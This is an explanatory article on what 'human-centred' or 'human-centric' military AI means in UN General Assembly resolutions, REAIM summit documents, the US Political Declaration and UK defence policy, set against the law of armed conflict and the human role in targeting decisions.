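# Human-centred AI in international security and what it commits states to

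## Military AI, the law of armed conflict and the origin of the phrase

Human-centred artificial intelligence (AI) is AI whose design and use give priority to people. The phrase first spread in civilian technology policy. States now also use it in United Nations General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain, where they write "human-centric" without defining it. Readers need to know where AI can enter a military decision, and what the law already requires of the people making it, to understand what a government accepts when it votes for such a resolution.

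AI here means software that does tasks which used to need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which developers train the software on data instead of writing out its rules.

### From sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, an army suspects that its enemy moves rocket launchers under tarpaulins along a rural road, and sends a surveillance drone to film the traffic. Someone has to notice a suspicious truck in hours of video (detection). Someone then has to establish what the truck is and who uses it by comparing the images with intercepted calls and footage from earlier flights (analysis). A staff officer proposes options, such as striking or continuing to watch (recommendation). A commander chooses the truck as a target (selection), a crew releases a weapon (engagement), and an analyst checks what the weapon hit and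 whether a second strike is necessary (assessment).

AI can be used at every one of these steps. The public summary of the US Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy describes software that extracts useful information from imagery (detection) and software that generates options for commanders (recommendation). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of war, gives a much longer list in its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). The list covers decisions about whom or what to attack and when, whom to detain and for how long, and military strategy up to the use of nuclear weapons.

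An error made early in the targeting process can carry through to the decision to strike. If detection software labels a grain truck as a launcher, the analyst, the staff officer and the commander may all rely on that label, and the person who approves the strike may never look at the raw video.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In the invented case, the crew would launch a munition towards the road, and it would find and strike the truck on its own. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or options to a person who decides. Autonomy does not require AI. As the ICRC pointed out, air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple, rule-based software. A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous, since a drone may use it only to navigate.

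The same target-recognition software can be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, and the difference is whether the software or a person starts the attack. The ICRC considers software that directly initiates an attack to be, in effect, an autonomous weapon. It added in a later explainer that a decision-support system feeding a weapon does not become an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker. The distinction is much less clear if that person only presses a key each time a recommendation appears.

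Writers on military AI often sort systems by the human's role in the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the strike or can intervene once the system is running.

These labels give a person's position and very little else. Suppose an officer approves eighty recommended targets in an hour. She is in the loop for every one of them, with 45 seconds for each. Suppose another officer switches a ship's air defences to automatic for ten minutes, against incoming missiles only, over a stretch of sea that he knows to be empty. He is merely on the loop, yet he may have exercised far more judgement. The ICRC named four things that decide whether a person's involvement is worth anything:

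- whether she knows what state the system is in when she has to step in;
- whether she has time to intervene effectively;
- whether she trusts the system too much (automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking);
- whether she lets the system carry the moral responsibility for the result, which the ICRC called the "moral buffer".

None of the four can be inferred from a loop label. The labels also tend to describe only the engagement step, and a system can have a human in the loop there even when every earlier step is heavily automated.

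### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war whatever technology is used. Three of its rules apply directly to the commander looking at the truck.

*Distinction* permits attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An army may strike a truck carrying enemy rockets, but not one carrying grain to market.

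*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who could lawfully hit a launcher on an empty road would probably have to hold fire if it were parked next to a crowded clinic.

*Precautions in attack* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to reduce the risk to civilians further. For example, if the truck will leave the village in twenty minutes and will still be within reach, the crew should wait.

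A fourth duty applies earlier and falls more on ministries than on commanders. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) must conduct a *legal review* of new weapons during development and acquisition, and before using them in conflict. A ministry that wants to buy the munition from the invented case would have to check, before any unit receives it, whether troops can use it lawfully on roads where launchers and grain trucks look alike. The ICRC called such reviews a common-sense measure for states outside the Protocol, which include the United States.

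Machine learning makes legal review of a weapon harder. The reviewer of an ordinary shell can test its blast and accuracy and expect the next shell to behave similarly. The ICRC explained that a machine-learning system builds its own rules from data, so even its developer may find it hard to say what it has learned, and it may respond differently when it meets the same situation again. If the system keeps learning in the field, it will eventually differ from the one the lawyers examined.

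Distinction, proportionality and precautions also all require judgement in the particular case. How much harm is "excessive", for example, depends on what a specific strike would achieve at the time. The ICRC's main legal argument follows from this. Because the rules address human beings and courts hold human beings responsible for violations, the ICRC argued, combatants cannot transfer the required judgements to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm". Armed forces must design and use AI in a way that leaves combatants able to make those judgements.

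It is hard to dispute that people bear the duty. How much control over the machine this requires is less settled, because a commander who knows how a weapon behaves and confines it to a place without civilians has arguably made the judgement in advance. States have disagreed about this for years in their negotiations on autonomous weapons.

### Treaties, resolutions, reports and declarations

The international texts on military AI differ greatly in legal force, so the same wording can be a legal duty in one and a statement of good intentions in another.

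| Kind of text | How states adopt it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each state chooses to join, usually by ratifying | Binds the states that join | Additional Protocol I |
| General Assembly resolution | By vote, or without a vote if nobody asks for one | Recommends; creates no legal duty about weapons | The resolutions that contain "human-centric" |
| Consensus report | All participating states accept it, or at least none objects | None by itself; records what every participant could live with | Reports of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons |
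| Political declaration | Those states that wish to endorse it do so | None; a public promise | Outcome documents of the REAIM summits |

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts worked on autonomous weapons for years and adopted its final report in September 2026. Governments also held a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

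The way states adopt a text affects its content. A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of the states that build the weapons. In a consensus body, any one of those states can block a sentence, so the final text is weaker but every state has accepted it. For example, the ICRC cites the expert group's 2018 report for the states' recognition that "human responsibility" for the use of force "must be retained", which doesn't specify what a responsible human has to do. Within a resolution, preambular paragraphs state reasons and operative paragraphs state decisions or requests, so the same words carry more weight in an operative paragraph.

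### How "human-centred" reached the military

The European Union was using the phrase by April 2018, when the Commission published an AI strategy that it later described as putting people at the centre of AI development. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, a Commission policy paper of 8 April 2019, said that AI should be a tool that serves people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", and should enhance people's abilities, not replace them. Its examples included misdiagnosed cancers and unsuitable book recommendations. The Commission also hoped that "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would give European companies an advantage, and it announced that it would build an international consensus on the idea through the G7, the G20 and talks with other governments.

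On the same day, an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The first requirement in these non-binding guidelines was human agency and oversight. When the Commission endorsed them, it repeated the loop vocabulary and added "human-in-command", which covers the decision whether and when to use a system at all. It also gave a rule of thumb that would also suit weapons, which is that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The work was civilian, but the experts listed lethal autonomous weapons among the risks of AI, according to Legal Futures, a British legal news site.

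Six weeks later, on 22 May 2019, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The phrase appears in a recital, as "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", and in the heading of a principle, "Human-centred values and fairness". Under that heading the OECD listed freedom, dignity, privacy, equality and labour rights, among others, and asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", appropriate to the context. The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "human-centric" or "human-centred", so the phrase was already being left undefined before the UN resolutions. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group that includes China and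 Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text.

The OECD revised the Recommendation in 2024. It removed "human-centred" from the heading, which now refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, but kept "human-centred values" in the paragraph below. It also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and left the recital containing "human-centric" unchanged. The drafters probably found "human-centred" too vague and wanted a heading that named actual rights.

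The US Department of Defense adopted the wording before the OECD did. Cronk (2019), in *DOD Takes Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, reported the launch of the department's AI strategy on 12 February 2019. In the public summary, the department undertook to use AI "in a human-centered manner" to protect service members and civilians around the world, defend the country, make the organisation more efficient and spread AI across it. Under the first of these aims, it promised both fewer civilian casualties and "military advantage". It also said AI would "empower, not replace, those who serve". That last promise concerns the department's own personnel, whereas the Commission and the OECD were thinking mainly of citizens, consumers and workers.

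### What the ICRC asked for in 2019

The ICRC published its paper on 6 June 2019 with the subtitle "A human-centred approach". It cited the OECD principles, the European expert group's guidelines and the Pentagon strategy, so the wording was probably already circulating, although the ICRC credited none of them with it. The ICRC gave the phrase a different foundation, deriving its approach from international humanitarian law and from humanity, one of the Red Cross movement's founding principles. It began with the obligations of human beings in war and what they need to meet them.

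The ICRC's central request was that people keep control of any task, and use their own judgement in any decision, that could gravely affect someone's life. It put most weight on cases where life is at risk and specific rules of humanitarian law apply. The request extends well beyond autonomous weapons, which the ICRC called its most urgent concern. The ICRC described AI in decision-making as perhaps the "broadest and most far-reaching application", and it expected detention decisions to need similar care. It also discussed cyber operations and disinformation, though mostly to ask that attackers respect existing law.

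The ICRC wanted internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons. In 2019 it framed these largely as questions to governments about how much supervision and predictability were needed and what restrictions should apply to targets, places and duration. In an edited version published in its journal in March 2021, the ICRC turned the questions into proposals for controls on the weapon itself (its targets, its range in time and space, a means of deactivation), on the environment of use, above all the presence of civilians, and on the interaction between operator and machine. It also made a smaller change to its 2019 warning that algorithmic analyses might lead to worse decisions. The later version attributed this risk to "over-reliance" on such analyses, which moved part of the problem from the software to the person who reads its output.

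The ICRC's most demanding request concerned speed. Armed forces buy AI partly to act faster, but the ICRC wrote that systems may have to inform decisions at "human speed", even where the machine could go faster. Its cautious phrase "may need to be" suggests that it knew how much it was asking. It also admitted an "inherent tension" between developing machines to do human tasks and keeping humans central.

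In the paper, the ICRC wrote that it does not oppose new technologies of warfare in themselves, and that decision-support systems may help people comply with the law and spare civilians by gathering information faster and more widely. But it did not consider human control sufficient, and also asked for predictable and reliable systems, explanations of their output, attention to bias, and rigorous testing in realistic conditions. The paper's best-known example was an image classifier that researchers had tricked into labelling a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Image recognition has advanced since then, but the ICRC still worries about deliberate deception, and its current guidance describes AI as particularly vulnerable where opponents try to mislead it.

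The ICRC again calls for "a genuinely human-centred approach" in *What you need to know about artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, and adds that nobody should outsource legal obligations to machines. The 2019 paper does not bind states, and it has legal weight only where it restates rules that already bind them. The ICRC also wrote that such general principles may need more specific rules for particular applications and circumstances.

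## What the resolutions and declarations commit states to

According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the General Assembly first considered military AI in 2024. Until then, it had passed resolutions only on peaceful uses of AI, and smaller groups of states had discussed military AI outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, drafted the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, 79/239, and a follow-up in 2025, 80/58. Both resolutions include the term "human-centric" and place very few demands on the governments that voted for them.

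### The wording of the 2024 resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) uses "human-centric" once, in the second of eighteen preambular paragraphs. In it, the Assembly stresses that states should ensure "responsible application" of AI in the military domain. For the purpose of the resolution, this includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use in line with international law.

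This sentence defines "responsible application". The definition includes the term "human-centric", which the resolution doesn't define. The word "includes" leaves the list open, so responsible application could involve other things. The words "for the purpose of this resolution" limit the definition to this document, so a government that voted yes hasn't agreed to use the word "responsible" in this way anywhere else. Compliance with international law is the only item on the list whose content a reader can look up in other texts.

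The only other passage about what people do is the ninth preambular paragraph, in which the Assembly is "mindful" that states need to put suitable safeguards in place, including "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". This is more concrete than an adjective, since an officer either exercises judgement and control or doesn't. But a measure can relate to human judgement without securing much of it. For example, a one-page instruction telling officers to think before they approve a target would qualify. The paragraph also covers only the use of force, so it leaves out decisions about detention, for which the ICRC had wanted similar care.

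The rest of the preamble applies the resolution to the whole life of a military AI system, from "pre-design" through sale and procurement to decommissioning, and excludes civilian AI. The Assembly mentions better compliance with humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians, as a possible benefit. Its list of risks is longer and includes an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, the spread of the technology to non-state groups and biased data.

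The nine operative paragraphs contain neither "human-centric" nor "human judgment". In the first, the Assembly affirms that international law applies "to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. This wording is nearly circular, which probably made it easier to accept, and it doesn't settle which law governs a particular strike. The second to fifth paragraphs only encourage states to address opportunities and challenges, keep assessing the implications and hold exchanges on responsible application, and encourage UN bodies to spread knowledge if there is voluntary funding. In the sixth, the Assembly more firmly resolves to "bridge the divides between countries", but it then calls on states to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis".

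The operative part refers to "human-centric" AI indirectly. Its fifth and sixth paragraphs mention "responsible application", and the sixth also mentions "responsible artificial intelligence". If the preamble's definition applies to these terms, the Assembly has asked states to discuss human-centred military AI and share good practices for it. This is the strongest legal reading the phrase could support, and because the request is voluntary, a state that shared nothing would not breach it.

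The resolution required action only from the UN itself. In the seventh and eighth paragraphs, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report by the next session. In the ninth, it put the subject on that session's agenda.

The resulting document, A/80/78, came out in 2025 and was the Secretary-General's first report on military AI, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a review of the year from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its mandate was to summarise states' views, catalogue existing and proposed norms, and print the submissions in an annex. It also had to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which the Geneva expert group was already handling. The report is best read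 as a record of positions, because governments did not negotiate the summary and did not endorse each other's views by sending in submissions. Russia, for example, submitted a detailed statement of its position although it had voted against the resolution that asked for it.

### What the 2025 follow-up added

The Netherlands and South Korea presented their second draft, L.46, to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial, automatically generated record of the debate on 6 November 2025, is the best guide to what governments thought they were voting on. The Dutch delegate described a three-day informal exchange in Geneva as the main new element. The sponsors also put a reference to the 2024 resolution at the top, which moved the definition of responsible application from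 the second preambular paragraph to the third.

The committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs before voting on the whole draft. It kept the third preambular paragraph, which contains the definition, by 148 votes to 2 with 7 abstentions, and the tenth by 147 to 2 with 8 abstentions. The order of the paragraphs and the delegates' comments suggest that the tenth is the former ninth, which contains the safeguards for human judgement and control.

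The new decisions are in operative paragraphs 9 and 10. The Assembly decided to convene the Geneva exchange so that states could "further share perspectives" on the Secretary-General's report, including proposed norms and next steps. It opened the meeting to all states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. UNODA had to support the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary at its 2026 session. The committee's secretary estimated that the meeting would cost about $78,000, with $65,700 for conference services, $9,500 for travel and $2,400 for a sound technician.

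### What a vote in favour does

Assembly resolutions on states' weapons are only recommendations, so a vote for either text creates no legal duty to make military AI human-centred. A government that voted for resolution 79/239 in 2024 would not violate it by buying a targeting system that left its officers no time to exercise judgment. Using the system might well violate humanitarian law, but that would be equally true without the resolution.

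A resolution can still have legal effects through customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that Assembly resolutions can sometimes help prove this belief, depending on their content and how states adopted them. The Court found that the Assembly's many resolutions against nuclear weapons did not prove it, partly because large numbers of states had voted against them or abstained.

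By contrast, few states opposed the military AI resolutions, but an undefined adjective in a preamble is a poor statement of a legal rule. The opponents in 2025 also included the United States, Russia and Israel, whose practice would matter a good deal in showing that a customary rule exists.

The political effects are easier to see. A government that voted yes has publicly accepted that human judgement and control belong among the safeguards for military AI, and its parliament, its allies and journalists can ask what it has done about them. Diplomats also tend to reuse wording from earlier resolutions, because they can present it as already accepted by most states. In 2025, for example, Mexico voted for the resolution but abstained on some paragraphs because it thought they could affect how the Assembly treats the subject in future. Belarus, Iran and Russia also went through the text paragraph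 by paragraph, which suggests that they did not consider the preamble harmless.

A state can use an explanation of vote to record what it does not accept, which makes it harder for others to cite its vote as agreement later. If it keeps objecting while a customary rule is forming, it may also avoid being bound by that rule.

### Why the United States changed its vote

In November 2024 the First Committee approved the first text by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations press release *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour.

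A year later it voted against the second text, which the committee approved by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives the same result. (A widely read American account gives 166 votes in favour, which is probably a slip.) The plenary vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as opposed, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining. China did not vote against the texts or abstain in either 2024 or 2025.

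Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, linked the change in the American position to President Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten development. The delegation itself told the committee that the administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American "war fighters", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegation added that the United States had been the first country to issue a military policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI, and that it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN.

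The American argument is hard to accept as a description of the text, because the resolution sets up no regime and its main new decision was to hold three days of talks. The argument makes more sense as a prediction. The sponsors had described a "step by step" process and said that they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", so a government that wants no UN rules on military AI has some reason to object at the start.

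The United States rejected the references to human rights law in the second preambular paragraph and the first operative one, but it did not criticise the term "human-centric". It may not have opposed the definition at all, since only two states voted against that paragraph, and Russia and Iran had both announced beforehand that they would. The Pentagon had also used "human-centered" in its 2018 strategy. The 2024 resolution, which the United States had supported, contained the same reference to human rights law in its first operative paragraph. The American position therefore seems to have changed much more because of the change of administration than because of the sponsors' revisions.

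### Objections to an undefined word

Russia objected to the definition, telling the committee that the concept of responsible use was an "exclusively Western approach". It said the concept was built on criteria that lack consensus support and are not found in humanitarian law, such as the demand for human-centred, reliable and trustworthy AI. Russia is right that the treaties of humanitarian law do not use the phrase "human-centred". But this does not refute the idea, because those treaties place duties on people, whatever one calls AI that respects those duties.

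Russia also said that the sponsors exaggerated the risks of AI, and that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation. It objected to the role given to companies, academics and campaigners, and to the endorsement of "non-inclusive" formats, mainly the REAIM summits. It saw little use in the Geneva exchange, arguing that states could discuss the same things in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost, and that the sponsors had left the structure of the discussion and the status of its final report unclear.

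Some supporters of the resolution also made these complaints. Mexico, which voted yes, objected that the text repeatedly used "responsible" although states had not yet agreed on what it means and the sponsors had decided the matter in advance. It also disliked the recognition of talks among small groups of like-minded countries. But Mexico wanted a stronger text, and regretted the resistance to a clear reference to meaningful human control (the transcript has "significant human control", probably from the interpretation). Egypt, which also voted yes and belonged to the group that prepared the draft, said that human control should not be "referenced in a thinned out manner" where human life is at stake, and that the terms judgement, control and use need clear definitions. It added that the possible benefits of AI should not be put on the same level as its risks.

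Iran and Belarus also complained of vagueness, but they feared that the phrase "responsible application" might restrict them, while other states feared it would restrict nobody. Iran called it an "ambiguous notion" that tended to be restrictive, and tied this to its concern that a few countries might monopolise the technology. It also thought it premature to say that international law, humanitarian law and human rights law fully apply to AI. Belarus said key concepts lacked clear definitions and wanted to leave the subject to existing forums, including the Geneva expert group. Leaving the phrase undefined let 167 states vote for the text, and a definition strict enough to satisfy Egypt and Mexico would probably have lost the sponsors some of those votes.

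India's reservation is narrower and legally more precise. India (2025) voted for the resolution but abstained on the two paragraphs that mention human rights law. In its written explanation, it said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that human rights law places no duties on India there, even where armed forces use AI. It also denied that human rights law is a subject for the First Committee.

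The difference matters because human rights law is generally stricter about killing. The police may shoot to kill only as a last resort to protect life, whereas a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Human rights law also gives victims' families more ways to demand an investigation or go to court. India's position conflicts with that of the International Court of Justice, which has held that human rights law continues to apply in war, alongside the more specific rules of humanitarian law. The United States also rejected the reference, and Russia called it counterproductive to assert that human rights law applies to military AI.

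In civilian policy, such as the OECD's principles, much of the meaning of "human-centric" came from human rights. Several of the largest military powers do not accept human rights as a source for that meaning in war, so any meaning they give the term in military use will have to come from humanitarian law or their own policies.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the UN, governments have gone into more detail. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and published a revised text that November. By the end of 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not binding and does not rely on the phrase "human-centric". Its main statement about people is that military use of AI has to be accountable,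 including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

A chain of command shows who answers for a decision, but not how much that person must know or do. Other parts of the Declaration are more practical. Endorsing states should do the following:

- carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep their use of AI within the law;
- have senior officials oversee applications with high consequences;
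- train the people who use or approve the use of AI, so that they understand its limits, can make "context-informed judgments" and are less prone to automation bias;
- test systems rigorously for well-defined uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

States that endorsed the Declaration also promised to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. A government that had no training programme, or had published nothing, would have broken its promise, and outsiders could check this at least in part. The UN resolutions contain nothing comparable for states. The Declaration also has loopholes, since each government decides what is "appropriate" and nobody inspects the result. But it does cover what the person in charge knows, which was one of the ICRC's main concerns.

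The first REAIM summit produced a Call to Action that about sixty governments endorsed, including the United States and China. They said they would "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. This wording commits them only to effort, so a government can keep the promise without succeeding. They also asked for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacity, a sensible point that later diplomatic texts have mostly left out.

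The Blueprint for Action from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, says that AI applications in the military domain "should be ethical and human-centric" and that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". It also asks states to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force, and has a sentence on nuclear weapons. About sixty states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. The General Assembly's wording on safeguards, from three months later, is nearly the same, and South Korea was a main sponsor of both texts. The drafting history therefore supports Russia's complaint that the resolutions promote the REAIM approach.

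The outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and asked governments for more risk assessment, testing and training. When the summit closed, 35 of the 85 states present had signed. (Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German technology site heise, counted 80 states.) Neither the United States nor China joined. The total was far below the sixty or so of the earlier summits, but some of the drop reflects slow decisions by governments, and Spain, the host, has since added names to its list of endorsers.

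Delegates gave Reuters two reasons at the time. Strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign any joint document. Some were also uncomfortable with policies more concrete than those of 2024, even though the text was not binding. The second reason is more worrying for anyone who hopes to define "human-centric" step by step, because it suggests that support shrinks as the wording becomes concrete enough to be useful. One summit can't prove this, especially in a bad diplomatic year, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

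The A Coruña summit also casts doubt on the explanation the United States gave in New York three months earlier, when it objected to the UN as a forum and welcomed engagement elsewhere. REAIM is outside the UN, and the United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. It did not endorse the third, which suggests that it is now reluctant to make joint commitments on military AI in general, or at least those it does not lead.

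### The Geneva exchange and the 2026 session

The exchange the Assembly had ordered took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described it as the first such gathering under UN auspices and reported that the United States was among the countries that stayed away. Government and academic experts explained how armed forces already use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, and so increase the danger of escalation and civilian deaths.

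The most concrete commitment in resolution 80/58 led to a meeting where participants discussed possible rules. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. None of these won consensus, and Klare described Russia as "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

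The calendar in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) set 15 October 2026 as the deadline for new drafts and reserved 30 October to 6 November for votes. Searches of UN pages and news coverage into November 2026 found no successor to resolution 80/58, though one may exist. The committee did vote on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that vote belongs to a separate series of resolutions.

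CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, covers a Russian draft resolution on AI from the same autumn. The draft expressly excludes military uses, so it is not a successor to the military texts. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, and the plenary is due to consider it in December. It includes a commitment to respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which Russia had found counterproductive for military AI a year earlier. CNews also reports that at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's record on the military texts is less clear, since it endorsed the first REAIM document but not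 the two more detailed ones that followed.

### The texts compared

The last column of the table lists only the duties that each document creates. Humanitarian law binds the same governments whether or not they endorsed any of these documents.

| Text | Wording about people | Legal force | Support | Duty whose breach someone could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | "within a responsible human chain of command and control"; training for "context-informed judgments" | Political promise | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the United States; not China or Russia | No legal duty. A state without training, or without any published information, would have broken its promise |
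| REAIM, The Hague (2023) | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | Political promise | About 60 states, including the United States and China | None; states promised only to "work to ensure" it |
| REAIM, Seoul (2024) | "ethical and human-centric"; "appropriate human involvement" | Political promise | About 60 states, including the United States; not China | None that is clear, because "appropriate" sets no minimum |
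| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | "human-centric"; "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force" (both preambular) | Recommendation | 165–2–6 in committee; the United States in favour | None for states. The Secretary-General had to report, and did |
| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | "human-centric" in the third preambular paragraph; safeguards apparently in the tenth | Recommendation | 167–5–5 in plenary; the United States against | None for states. The UN had to hold a three-day meeting, which it did, and summarise it |
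| REAIM, A Coruña (2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command (paraphrased) | Political promise | 35 states at the close and some later; neither the United States nor China | No legal duty. A state that did no testing or training would have ignored what it endorsed |

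## Four meanings of "human-centred"

Governments that accept "human-centric" military AI can be thinking of the civilians near a strike, the commander who answers for it, or the operator at the screen. Chinese officials have their own phrase, which they translate as "people-centered" and often use alongside points about development and sovereignty. A government can hold several of these readings at once, as the United Kingdom does, but they lead to different decisions about which systems an army should use.

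### Protecting the people whom force affects

On the protective reading, military AI is human-centred if it reduces the harm that war does to people. The legal basis is the principle of humanity, which forbids suffering and destruction that no legitimate military purpose requires. The Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention contains an early version of this principle. The clause leaves people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" where no treaty rule covers a case.

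Lawyers disagree about how much the principle of humanity adds. Some think the treaties have already built it into distinction, proportionality and precautions, so it forbids nothing further. Others use it to interpret those rules where their wording leaves room. For example, attackers must take "feasible" precautions. On this view, if software could show a planner that the school beside a target empties at three o'clock, the principle is a reason to treat that check as feasible, and therefore compulsory. The ICRC based its 2019 human-centred approach partly on this principle. In the Secretary-General's 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Austria suggested AI projects designed specifically to help protect civilians.

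The British government has turned the protective reading into policy. "Human-centricity" is the first of five ethical principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry uses the word to cover everyone a system affects, including civilians and even "targets of military action", whereas engineers might expect it to refer to the operator's screen and controls. Ministry staff must treat all these people with respect, and the effects of AI should "prioritise human life and wellbeing" while "taking account of military necessity". *The UK's AI Principles*, an online guide to the policy, says the principle covers "everyone, not just the operator". The UK government named the principle again in its 2025 submission to the UN.

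The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to its staff, made the principle into a procedure. Project teams must identify everyone whom a system could affect, assess the impact on each group, and show that the good effects outweigh the bad. They must repeat the analysis for every level of autonomy at which the system can run. The ministry tells them to consider physical harm, health, access to food, cultural heritage and even the electricity that large language models consume. (It announces seven factors and then lists eight.)

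This is a balancing test, and AI can pass it easily if the alternative is worse. The ministry wrote in 2022 that there may be "a strong ethical case" for a system that leads to a better outcome. The directive also separates harmful effects from "intended military effects", so deliberately killing an enemy soldier presumably doesn't count against the system.

### Keeping commanders in charge

Under the command reading, AI is human-centred if commanders can still decide what their forces do and can answer for it afterwards. This was the main focus of the 2023 Political Declaration, which refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control". States used almost the same words in their submissions to the Secretary-General. The Pentagon's promise that AI would "empower, not replace, those who serve" also fits this reading.

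The UK Ministry of Defence deals with command under a separate principle, "Responsibility". It wrote of AI systems that "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". Someone has to be responsible for each part of a system from development to disposal. The officer who takes charge of a system should accept it only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. This gives the officer a reason to refuse, which most diplomatic texts don't. But the ministry doesn't think control always requires a person to watch the system in real time, since a commander can also exercise it by setting limits in advance.

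Armed forces have their own reasons to want commanders to control AI systems, whatever they think of humanitarian arguments. A general can't carry out a plan with systems that pursue other goals, and a court martial can only try a person. But the command reading sets no limit on harm to civilians, because a commander in full control of every system can still order a reckless attack.

### Designing for the operator

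In engineering, human-centred design means studying the people who will use a product and building it around what they can and can't do. The UK Ministry of Defence requires this in its directive under the heading "Human Centred AI Design", nine pages after the section on human-centricity. The ministry uses these two similar terms for different duties.

For operator design, project teams have to:

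- find out who the users are, and write requirements for their needs that testers can check;
- involve users in development and testing, including after developers update or retrain the software;
- analyse which tasks should go to the person and which to the machine, and make sure that people remain accountable for the effects.

The ministry also wants interfaces that help users understand how the system behaves, and training with unusual cases, so that users learn when to trust it. Where software gives an operator advice, the team should identify other sources for the same information so that the operator can check the advice.

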